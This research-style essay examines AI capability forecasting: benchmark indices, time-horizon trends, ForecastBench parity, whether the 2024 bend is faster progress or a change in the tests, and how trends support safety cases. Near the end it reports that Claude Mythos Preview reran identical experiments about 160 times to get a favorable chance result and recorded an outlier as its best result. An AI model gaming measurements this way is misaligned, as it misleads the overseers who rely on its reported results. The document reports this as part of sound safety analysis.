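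The line's starting point heavily affects how far short such a forecast falls. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, five models set records from GPT-4 to the start of September 2024. A line through their scores rises 2.3 points a year and gives 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Adding LLaMA-65B, a much weaker Meta model released 18 days before GPT-4, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the forecast to 140. These ability estimates also use results published after 2024, so a strict backtest would redo them using only the scores available at the time.

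Ho and colleagues also forecast future progress in late 2025, estimating that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is worth about 24 points on the public index, so they were predicting a rise of about 13 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150. That implies a score of 161 in June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. For November it implies between 166 and 167, well below Claude Fable 5.2's 174, and even the top of the interval for the slope gives only 170. The conversion between scales is rough, but the forecast did well for most of a year before the latest models exceeded it.

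Extending the same line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks. The interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a more than 11-fold range, because small errors on a logarithmic scale become large errors in hours or weeks. Uncertainty in the slope alone would produce a range that wide over three years, so the interval appears to leave out the error in converting index scores to hours.

### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

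On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra extended the 2019–2025 trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent pace was faster.

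Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours in February. In early March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The January forecast was low because of the choice of trend. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, five hours grows to about 18 with a seven-month doubling time and to about 49 with a four-month one. It was not yet clear from the data which rate would continue, and Cotra's median was much closer to the slower one.

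The March revision relied on a test that was running out of hard tasks. If the horizon was about 40 hours in November and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 50 hours at the end of December. That is roughly twice the January median and half the March figure, so on a logarithmic scale the revision may have been off by about as much as the original forecast. The comparison is loose, but a forecaster should not revise a trend much because of one measurement whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra also had other reasons for the revision, such as agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

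### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were also too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own formal forecasts, made after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, did better than most:

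| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | over 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

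Todd counts the two benchmark scores as clear misses and says the other three are within the stated ranges, although the revenue forecast may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread raw percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% (0.7 logits) is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20% (0.8 logits), and much larger than one from 10% to 12% (0.2 logits).

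A forecast on the ability scale would have been much closer to the actual FrontierMath score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27%. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain about 20 ECI points by the end of 2026. The FrontierMath score would then reach 64% if it rose as gradually with ability as scores on WeirdML do, or 96% if it rose as steeply as scores on ARC-AGI. The forecast of 32% implied a gain of only about 0.2 logits in more than a year.

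Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath in June 2026 may have helped models reach 94%. But the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so the forecast would have been too low even without the repair. LiveCodeBench Pro's problems also change, and Todd's review does not separate any change in their difficulty from the models' progress.

Forecasts that do not depend on a benchmark also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, reports that AI solved one in September 2026. Changes in test difficulty cannot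 explain these misses. However, all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, so they are better treated as evidence of one period of unexpectedly fast progress than as many independent tests of forecasting methods.

### ForecastBench: a benchmark with ever-new questions

ForecastBench measures how well AI systems predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are based on data series (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year). The other half come from prediction markets and similar websites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). Nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in any model's training data. However, some sets of questions are harder than others.

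Each forecast receives a Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the original *ForecastBench* (2024) results, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.076, the median forecast of the public scored 0.096, and the best AI model scored 0.130.

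Everyone in that comparison had answered the same questions. To compare forecasters who answered different ones, the Institute introduced a difficulty-adjusted score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For market questions, the difficulty comes from the market's Brier score. For data questions, it comes from a fitted model that assigns a number to each forecaster and each question, and adds the forecaster's number to the question's to get the expected Brier score. This is similar to the Rasch model, but uses Brier scores instead of log odds.

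Suppose the average difficulty is 0.12. A forecaster who scores 0.18 on questions with a difficulty of 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.10. Another who scores 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08 gets 0.14. The first is the better forecaster on this measure, despite having a worse raw score.

The adjustment assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. It also assumes that market prices stay equally accurate over time. If AI traders made the markets more accurate, questions would appear easier, and a forecaster whose skill had not changed would get a worse adjusted score.

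Old models are also less reliable anchors here than on other benchmarks. Their knowledge of the world goes out of date, so they may forecast worse each year. The fit would then overestimate both the difficulty of the new questions and the ability of newer models. ForecastBench limits this problem by including the current value of each data series in the question.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

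The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 had not answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depended entirely on models that linked the two sets of questions. GPT-4.5 had also relied heavily on the market's forecast, which was included in the prompt for market questions. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for models that do not see the market's forecast, where scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the main leaderboard.

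They also projected separate parity dates for the two kinds of question, March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for data questions. The overall score is the average of the two, so the overall line should have reached parity by June as well. It instead reached parity five months later, probably because each line was fitted to a different set of record-setting models. The choice of frontier models can therefore move a forecast date by months.

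In March 2026, the Institute changed the benchmark's unit to an index equal to 100 × (1 − √score). Always answering 50% earns 50 on this index, and an adjusted score of 0.081 earns about 72. A linear fall in the Brier score becomes a slightly accelerating rise on the index.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May 2026, a month before the projected date. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, about four months before the projected date and well inside the projection's interval. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

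The early date is partly due to a change in what the benchmark was testing. The 2025 trend was for models with simple prompts and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind such specialised systems and expects them to match the top human forecasters by the end of the year. If this is right, the original projection was almost exactly accurate for the kind of model it described.

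Whether AI systems have reached parity is less certain. A test that finds no significant difference may have too little data to detect one. The Institute warns that its link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which forecast better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It bears more on how well people can forecast than on whether the AI systems have improved.

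A contest on shared questions avoids the linking problem. The forecasting site Metaculus has run several between its professional forecasters and AI systems, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far a team of the best AI systems finished behind the professionals in each:

| Season | Points behind per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
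| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant, though the four best individual forecasters were all human. These results support rough parity between the teams without any adjustment for difficulty, but they are a poor basis for extrapolation. A line through the first four seasons has the AI team falling a further 3.5 points behind every quarter, but the team then almost caught up. Even when both sides answer the same questions, the gap between them can depend on how much difference skill can make on that season's questions.

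The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This would let the Institute compare superforecasters with current AI systems on the same questions, instead of indirectly through a series of older models spanning two years.

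## Whether a bend in the trend is faster progress or a change in the tests

The backtest from September 2024 fell short, and Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is steeper than its line for earlier ones. Both suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Researchers measure such a change with the slope ratio, the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. A slope ratio of 2 means only that the line became twice as steep. To conclude that progress became twice as fast, a forecaster must also accept four premises:

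1. The bend is too large to come from chance errors in the models' estimated abilities.
2. One unit of ability is the same amount of improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.
3. The tests in use after the bend measure the same mix of skills as the tests in use before it.
4. A gain on the tests goes with the same gain in real-world capability throughout.

### How often chance produces a bend

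Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting accelerations in AI progress. It fits a line with one break to frontier models' abilities over time, estimating the date of the break from the data, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it exceeds a threshold.

The method was tested on simulated data, where the right answer was known. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years. Ability rises by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rises at the original rate throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

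When the simulated progress was steady, the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. These false alarms are common because a real acceleration has little effect at first. Three months after the pace doubles, the frontier is about 0.14 units above the old trend, or about 3 points on the public index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 also extends about 3 points on either side of its score.

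Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has recently doubled, and assumes that the method detects 90% of real cases. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a real acceleration, and the method detects 90 of them. It also gives false alarms in 342 (38%) of the other 900. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to about 21%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 2%. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, an alarm would raise the probability to 42%, and with a rate of 54%, to only 16%.

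The method is therefore better at ruling out an acceleration than at establishing one, and Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further study. The 38% also counts only false alarms that arise by chance. Benchmark difficulty rose steadily in the simulations, so they do not show how often a change in test design would cause a false alarm.

### The bend in spring 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's slope increased from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold was 2, so their method did not flag the break. But a ratio of 1.95 is almost the same evidence as one of 2.05, so an interval for the ratio is more useful than a yes or no.

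Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives such an interval. Its data run from December 2021 to December 2025 and include 17 record-setting models. The best-fitting bent line rises 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. The ratio of the slopes is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The Bayes factor favouring a bent line over a straight one is 5.7, which raises a 50% prior probability of a bend to 85% and a 10% prior to 39%. This comparison leaves out smooth curves, which might fit as well as a sudden break.

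The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024, just after the interval ends. The fitting method may explain this mismatch. It requires the two lines to meet at the break, so if ability jumped in September, the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the new level.

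Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking its predictions for the next six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), the best fit was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

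The slope ratio also depends heavily on which early models the forecaster includes. Epoch AI's September 2026 trends of 14 and 6 points a year give a ratio of 2.3. Replacing the earlier trend with the backtest's lines gives a ratio of about 6 without LLaMA-65B and 1.5 with it. The line gets steeper in every version, so chance probably does not explain the whole bend, but "twice as fast" is only one of several widely differing estimates.

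### Lewis's objection

Epoch AI's post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as better suited than METR's measure to "understanding the pace of progress in general". Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure can show the general pace of progress.

Measuring pace requires an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, like a degree on a thermometer. Benchmark results show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The distances between ECI scores depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and the data can hardly show whether another curve would be better. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line explained 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

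Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem as long as every benchmark has the same one. Even replacing the models' index scores with their ranks changes the results little, with a correlation of about 0.97. Lewis is more doubtful that all benchmarks share one curve shape and differ only in difficulty and steepness, and sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models.

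Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis replies that the estimated sizes come from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

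Time horizons have a similar weakness, because the size of an advance depends on the scale used. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds it implausible that one update outdid all earlier progress, but no measurement shows that doublings are the right scale.

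Lewis also argues that tests develop together with models. Benchmark makers design tests, and researchers choose them, to distinguish among current and near-future models. If progress slows while each new test separates models more sharply over a narrower range of ability, the two changes could cancel out and leave a straight trend line. A real speed-up could be hidden if new tests instead separated models less sharply over a wider range. Researchers can use item response theory to tell these cases apart, but only if the curve relating ability to score has the same basic shape for every test. School testers face the same difficulty in vertical scaling, which places tests for different grades on one scale.

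Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis suggests that these benchmarks skewed the single scale towards what reasoning models do best. In the ECI data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, or about twice when the fit leaves out regularisation. If the same improvement produces larger score gains on newer tests, the trend line could bend without any change in the pace of progress.

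Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The cut-off at 2024 is arbitrary, and some release dates came from web searches. A simpler explanation for the difference in discrimination is that most of the tested models have an ECI near 150, so they score close to the maximum on older tests, and scores that high give the fit little information about steepness.

METR's trend may have the same flaw, because its suite combines several sets of tasks. Short, single-step software actions make up roughly the easiest quarter, and longer tasks make up most of the rest. Lewis finds that the models' raw scores began to rise faster at about 25%, where the suite shifts from the short tasks to the longer ones.

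Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they require many successful steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 independent steps 12% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. That improvement raises the success rate by about 0.75 logits on a single step and 1.4 logits on the chain. If a fit uses the same slope for short and long tasks, progress will appear to speed up when models reach the longer ones.

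Some evidence suggests that one curve fits the joined suite badly. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, the model's estimated horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its 50% point towards shorter tasks. If Lewis is right about both measures, the bends in METR's trend and the ECI have a common cause, so they do not confirm each other.

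### Steady progress on changing tests

A thought experiment shows when a change in tests would bend the line. Suppose the leading models steadily gain one logit a year in recall and 1.5 in reasoning. All tests measure recall until year 2 and reasoning after that. Some models take both kinds of test in year 2, and the fit uses their results to put the tests on one scale.

| Year | Recall | Reasoning | Index if the linking models differ in size | Index if the linking models are successive leaders |
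|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the fourth column, the linking models are small and large models from the same year, and extra size helps recall and reasoning equally. The fit therefore makes the two kinds of test equally steep, so each logit of reasoning counts as one unit. The index then rises by 1 a year before the switch and by 1.5 a year after it, although no skill has started to improve faster.

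In the last column, the linking models are the leading models from successive years. They differ by 1.5 logits on the reasoning tests for every logit on the recall tests. The fit therefore gives the reasoning tests a discrimination of 1.5 and divides their logits by 1.5, so the index remains a straight line.

In the case without a bend, the new tests have the higher estimated discrimination, or steepness. Lewis's figure of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that the bend is false, because the ECI fit already corrects for the steepness it has estimated. Only steepness that the fit misses can bend the line, and regularisation could cause it to miss some. If newer tests are twice as steep as older ones but the fit treats them as 1.5 times as steep, steady progress will appear to speed up by a factor of about 1.3. That would account for the low end of Epoch AI's interval but not its central estimate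 of 1.85.

The distortion could be larger if the models that link old tests to new ones differ from each other in other ways than successive leading models do. Researchers could investigate this by estimating the steepness of the new tests with different groups of linking models and comparing the results.

### Whether several measures agree

The best counterargument to Lewis is that several measures bend at about the same time. Epoch AI published this finding four months before Lewis's post, and its September update repeats it with newer data but does not discuss Lewis's objection. Lewis thanks two Epoch AI researchers, Barry and Denain, for comments on a draft, but adds that their help does not imply agreement. One commenter on the post says, without naming anyone, that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis.

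Agreement among the measures is stronger evidence when they are more independent. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, three independent alarms would raise a probability of 10% to about 60%, while three that always go off together would raise it only to 21%. The real measures are somewhere in between.

The mathematics index adds little independent evidence, because it uses several of the same benchmarks as the ECI. METR's trend adds more because it uses different tasks. Errors in the human completion times also probably did not create its bend, since Nguyen and Fithian found nearly the same pattern in abilities they had not converted to minutes. The size of the bend is less certain. Epoch AI estimates the speed-up in METR's trend at 40%, starting in October 2024, while a change in doubling time from seven months to four would be a speed-up of 75%.

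All three measures also join easier tests to harder ones and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have trained models heavily in these fields, where a program can check the answers. An acceleration there could be real without extending to other kinds of work.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a single benchmark, so joining different tests could not have bent its trend, and Lewis treats it as something like a control. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

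Ihle (2026), in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, converts the results on this benchmark into task lengths and finds that they doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The individual figures suggest a jump in the middle:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours |
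| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours |

The horizon doubled about 2.2 times in the first year. It then more than tripled in the three months when the first reasoning model came out, and afterwards doubled about 1.8 times a year. The early pace is uncertain because GPT-4's 95% interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes. Still, these results suggest a one-off gain from reasoning models, followed by roughly the old pace. New benchmarks cannot explain that gain, because all four models took the same kind of test.

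The combined evidence makes it likely that reasoning models brought a real advance in programming and mathematics. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI progress in general has been about twice as fast since spring 2024.

### Refits that would test the objection

To check whether their results depended on particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The average pace is therefore fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but they did not report whether the bend also remained.

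They also compared benchmarks created since 2024 that leading developers had reported at least once with those they had not. Models' abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against the idea that developers' tuning or selective reporting inflates the index. It does not address how benchmark makers design their tests.

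A more direct check would score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, so that no benchmark maker could have designed a test around its strengths. A reader suggested this to Lewis, who guesses that the speed-up would survive in a slightly weaker form but would not accept that as proof. If the speed-up disappeared, that would also be hard to interpret, because the newest models score near the maximum on many old tests and removing data can hide a real bend. Researchers could estimate how often the restriction hides a real bend by applying it to simulated data that contain a known acceleration.

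The same reader suggested letting a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after it. Fitting the data this way might reveal whether newer tests suit newer models especially well. Lewis also suggests using only benchmarks with similar discrimination, so that a change in average discrimination could not affect the trend.

Researchers could also refit the index with other curves. Ho and colleagues compared how well two curves fitted the scores, but not how much the trend bent under each. Lewis expects the bend to remain with most reasonable curves, and would take it as strong evidence that the bend was never real if it disappeared.

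Removing the bend entirely would require a large distortion of the scale. Every distance above the break, at about 128 where the frontier stood in April 2024, would have to shrink by about 46% to turn 15.5 points a year into 8.3. Any benchmark with a difficulty near 128 would then have a lopsided curve, with scores climbing almost twice as steeply above the midpoint as below it. Researchers could look for that shape in benchmarks with many results on both sides of the midpoint.

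### What survives a change of scale

If someone stretches some parts of the ability scale and squeezes others but keeps all the models in the same order, every slope and slope ratio can change, and an acceleration can become a slowdown. The dates on which new models set records stay the same.

Comparisons of pace also remain valid when the scale is stretched, if they cover the same part of it. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's models first reached 150 in August 2025 and passed 160 in April 2026, eight and a half months later. Anthropic's first passed 150 in February 2026 and 160 in June, four months later. Stretching the scale would change the scores of 150 and 160 but not these dates, so Anthropic would still have covered that range faster. Measurement error can still affect the size of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, and counting that as 150 lengthens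 Anthropic's time to six and a half months.

Measuring an acceleration means comparing progress on different parts of the scale. Models moved through one range of ability in 2023 and a higher one in 2025, and reordering or dating the models cannot show that the two ranges are equally wide.

Changing the index's scale also leaves predicted benchmark scores unchanged, provided that the forecaster adjusts each benchmark's curve to match. The old trend that included LLaMA-65B gave an ability of 140 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. On ARC-AGI's fitted curve, those abilities correspond to expected scores of about 24% and 72%. A forecaster who ignored the change in 2024 would have made that error even if the index's units were meaningless.

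The post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* proposes testing how well benchmarks predict the order in which AI will solve different tasks. A forecaster could rank unsolved tasks by estimated difficulty, then record the order in which models solve them. Comparing the two would show whether the difficulty scale orders real tasks correctly, even if its units are unequal.

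## Whether these trends can support claims in a safety case

Developers already use ability scales to argue that their models are safe, and an error in such an argument does more harm than a missed forecast. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue in a safety case that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Trends matter mainly to the first of these, called an inability argument.

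*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that because the model fails those tasks, it could not provide that help. The template sets out every claim with its supporting arguments and evidence, so critics can see which premise to challenge.

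Such an argument covers one model at one time. A developer who wants to extend it to the coming months, or to a new model without repeating every test, needs a capability trend claim. Three such claims have different premises:

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| **No acceleration:** progress has not sped up | The earlier period is a fair baseline. The data include the newest models, released or not. A real speed-up would be large enough to show above the errors. Changes in the tests have not hidden one. |
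| **Headroom:** no model will reach a dangerous threshold before the next assessment | The threshold has a known place on the scale. The estimate for the best current model is accurate. The pace will hold, or the margin is wide enough for a faster one. The next assessment will happen on time. |
| **Comparison:** a new model is no more capable than one already judged safe | The judgement on the old model was right and still applies. Both models took the tests under the same conditions. The tests are hard enough to separate them. A model that is no better overall is no better at the dangerous task. |

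All three also assume that the models tried their best on the tests and that reviewers can check the results.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to capability thresholds. In the version in force in April 2026, one threshold was AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, used a capability trend as evidence about this threshold.

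Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to make its own index, the AECI. The fit used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks linked the internal results to the public ones, so the AECI and Epoch AI's index are not interchangeable. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error.

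The company then fitted a line with one bend to the scores of its own record-setting models, using each model's best-scoring configuration. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The higher figure is a poor estimate of the pace of progress because Anthropic announced Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 61 days apart. An error of two points in the gap between their scores would change the later slope by about 12 points a year.

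Anthropic checked the fit by repeating it 100 times on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks, and by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It describes the ratio as relatively stable, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Randomly selecting from the same benchmarks cannot show how adding more at Mythos Preview's level would change the result.

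Every version of the fit curved upwards, so Anthropic could not claim that there had been no acceleration. Instead, it gave four arguments that AI had not caused the acceleration.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances, who had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this the evidence it is least able to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research, though it gave external reviewers more information.

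Anthropic also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on the slope would appear only with its successors. This is correct, but it weakens the measure as a safeguard, because a slope calculated at a model's release cannot rule out that the model has begun to speed up research.

The third consideration was that technical staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that research also depends on computing power for experiments, and that doubling the overall pace of research would take roughly ten times that uplift. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace, then a fourfold uplift multiplies it by only 1.3.

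That exponent is open to dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that a tenfold uplift would double the pace, in which case a fourfold uplift would multiply it by 1.5. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times. At that uplift, Anthropic's exponent would give a multiplier of 1.6 and Cotra's would give 2.1, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

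Finally, Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and some were careful execution of a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it investigated only the positive claims and would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed.

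Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave more weight to its daily experience with the model than to any of the four reasons. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, it ran about 160 more experiments on identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance, and recorded an outlier as its new best result.

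### Back to the trend, then above it

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. According to its system card, it scored 1.0 AECI points above the trend line through Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. At that rate, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

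This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off. The next release came nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, which was too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it, though Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Opus 4.7 also left the slope ratio unchanged, because the calculation includes only models that set a record. That rule suits a frontier trend, but it means weaker releases can never lower the ratio.

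Anthropic kept using the same index during 2026, but the models and dates behind the estimates changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 from a later card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models do not fit this explanation.

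Unreleased models belong in the data, but a developer must date them the same way as released ones. Suppose that progress is steady and models normally come out two months after they are ready. Suppose also that the chart dates every model by its release except the last, which is unreleased and dated to when it was ready. A gain that took 12 months then appears to have taken 10, which gives a slope ratio of 1.2 even though progress did not accelerate.

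Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of its models' risks, shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

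### METR's reviews

METR first reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026. The February Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research in any field was very low. This wording extends the conclusion to every weaker Anthropic model, so it includes a comparison claim.

METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The case relied on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also did not consider that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had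 automated any key field.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their agreement with the report therefore depended more on limited capabilities than on safeguards or alignment training, and that argument weakens as capabilities grow.

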